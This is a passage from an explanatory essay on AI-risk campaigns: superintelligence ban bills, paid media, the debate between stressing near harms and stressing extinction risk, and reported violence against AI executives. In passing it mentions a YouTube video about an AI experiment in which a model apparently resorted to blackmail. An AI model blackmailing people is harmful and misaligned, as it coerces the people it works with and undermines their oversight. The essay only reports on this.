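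Support held up fairly well when AI campaigners got a bill of their own. In September, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on superintelligence proposed by the Labour MP Alex Sobel. But the government said the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*), and such bills rarely become law without government support. The American bills were unlikely to pass in the Republican Congress, and Sanders intends to revive his when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

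Some of the people who build AI have joined in the warnings. In July 2026, employees of AI companies issued an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In September, several employees endorsed the bill by Sanders and Casar (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). One of them, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, thinks the most likely outcome on the present path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

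Campaigners are also paying to reach the public. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety charity, has funded 30 media projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month on them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views combined in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with a creator got 1.6 million. View counts measure only attention, the lowest level of outcome, and don't show how many viewers went on to sign or write anything.

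### Near harms first, or extinction?

Campaigners disagree about what to do with this record. Those who favour leading with near harms argue that people act on them. Messages about jobs and children ranked above extinction in the American study, messages about the environment did better than extinction in the British trial, and data centres have done better as an issue at the ballot box. A campaign that wins a local fight gains members, confidence and politicians who owe it something, and can then move on to larger dangers. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that the climate movement succeeded with a mixture of groups and tactics because the groups agreed on the goal of limiting warming.

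AI campaigners don't yet share such a goal. Pull the Plug and PauseAI UK marched together in February but called separate marches in the autumn. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, the appeal for its 5 December march, covers misinformation, surveillance, copyright and data centres but does not mention extinction. Anton Leicht, a researcher quoted by Transformer, fears that a broad movement would be taken over by crude slogans and push misguided proposals. A ban on data centres that use a lot of water, for instance, could simply move them to wetter places.

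The new Congress will test whether concern about near harms leads to concern about larger ones. Slade and colleagues count at least 47 winning candidates who had backed a federal moratorium on data centres. If most of them also support restrictions on superintelligence, the strategy will look better than it does now, although some may have held both views all along.

Advocates of stating the extinction risk plainly reply that their demand makes no sense without it, since smaller problems such as noisy cooling fans don't require a global treaty. da Rui and Fournes argue that a movement can't rally behind a hedged list of policies and needs one clear demand, which for them is a pause. They get some support from Johanna's results, in which the frightening article did most to win readers over to a pause, and from the fact that lawmakers did sign.

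It's less clear that the risk of extinction persuaded the lawmakers. ControlAI's statement also says that superintelligence would compromise national security and that specialised AI boosts growth. Berger told Ahmed that success for her would include serious investment in Britain's own AI, which isn't what most people who fear extinction want. Some signatories may have been thinking mainly about dependence on American and Chinese companies.

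Both sides also appeal to honesty. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" A campaigner who believes this and talks only about electricity bills is hiding her main reason for campaigning, and supporters who find out later may feel used. Campaigners who lead with near harms can answer that those harms are documented, while extinction is a forecast that most experts don't accept. Someone who isn't sure of the forecast would be dishonest to present it as settled. Both arguments imply that campaigners should say what they believe and how sure they are, and they lead to different messages only because campaigners hold different beliefs.

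Sincere warnings can still be inaccurate, though. ControlAI's statement for lawmakers says that experts want reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority. Its public petition makes the stronger claim that they have warned that AI "threatens human extinction". The YouTube creator Drew Spartz told an audience that his video about an AI experiment flopped until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, and that it then reached 10 million views. Hank Green, whose science channel ran an episode paid for by ControlAI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". Viewers who learn of this may wonder which warnings to believe, and readers in O'Boyle's study found doom headlines somewhat manipulative without any coaching.

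### Despair and reckless acts

Extreme alarm could also push a few people to violence. Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. A Substack account under the alleged attacker's name had a post about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed the rhetoric of "doomers", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Earlier, in late 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat an activist had purportedly made. Stop AI, the group the activist reportedly belonged to, condemned violence, as did PauseAI.

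This is weak evidence that warnings cause violence. A great many people have encountered the same argument without attacking anyone, and Lehane speaks for a company that campaigners want to restrain. But experiments couldn't detect the effect if it existed. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a warning reaches five million people and moves one in a million to violence. That would produce five attackers, and a trial with 1,200 participants would almost certainly include none of them. Hallam wanted a message that would affect a few listeners strongly, and a campaigner who achieves that can't control how all of them respond.

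Violence is easiest to justify for someone who is sure that everyone will die unless an AI company is stopped, and that no lawful action can stop it. Campaigners influence both beliefs. They can say that the danger is uncertain, which most of them believe, and they can offer lawful actions with some chance of working. PauseAI doesn't allow its members to do anything illegal, but that rule doesn't bind people who have only watched campaign videos.
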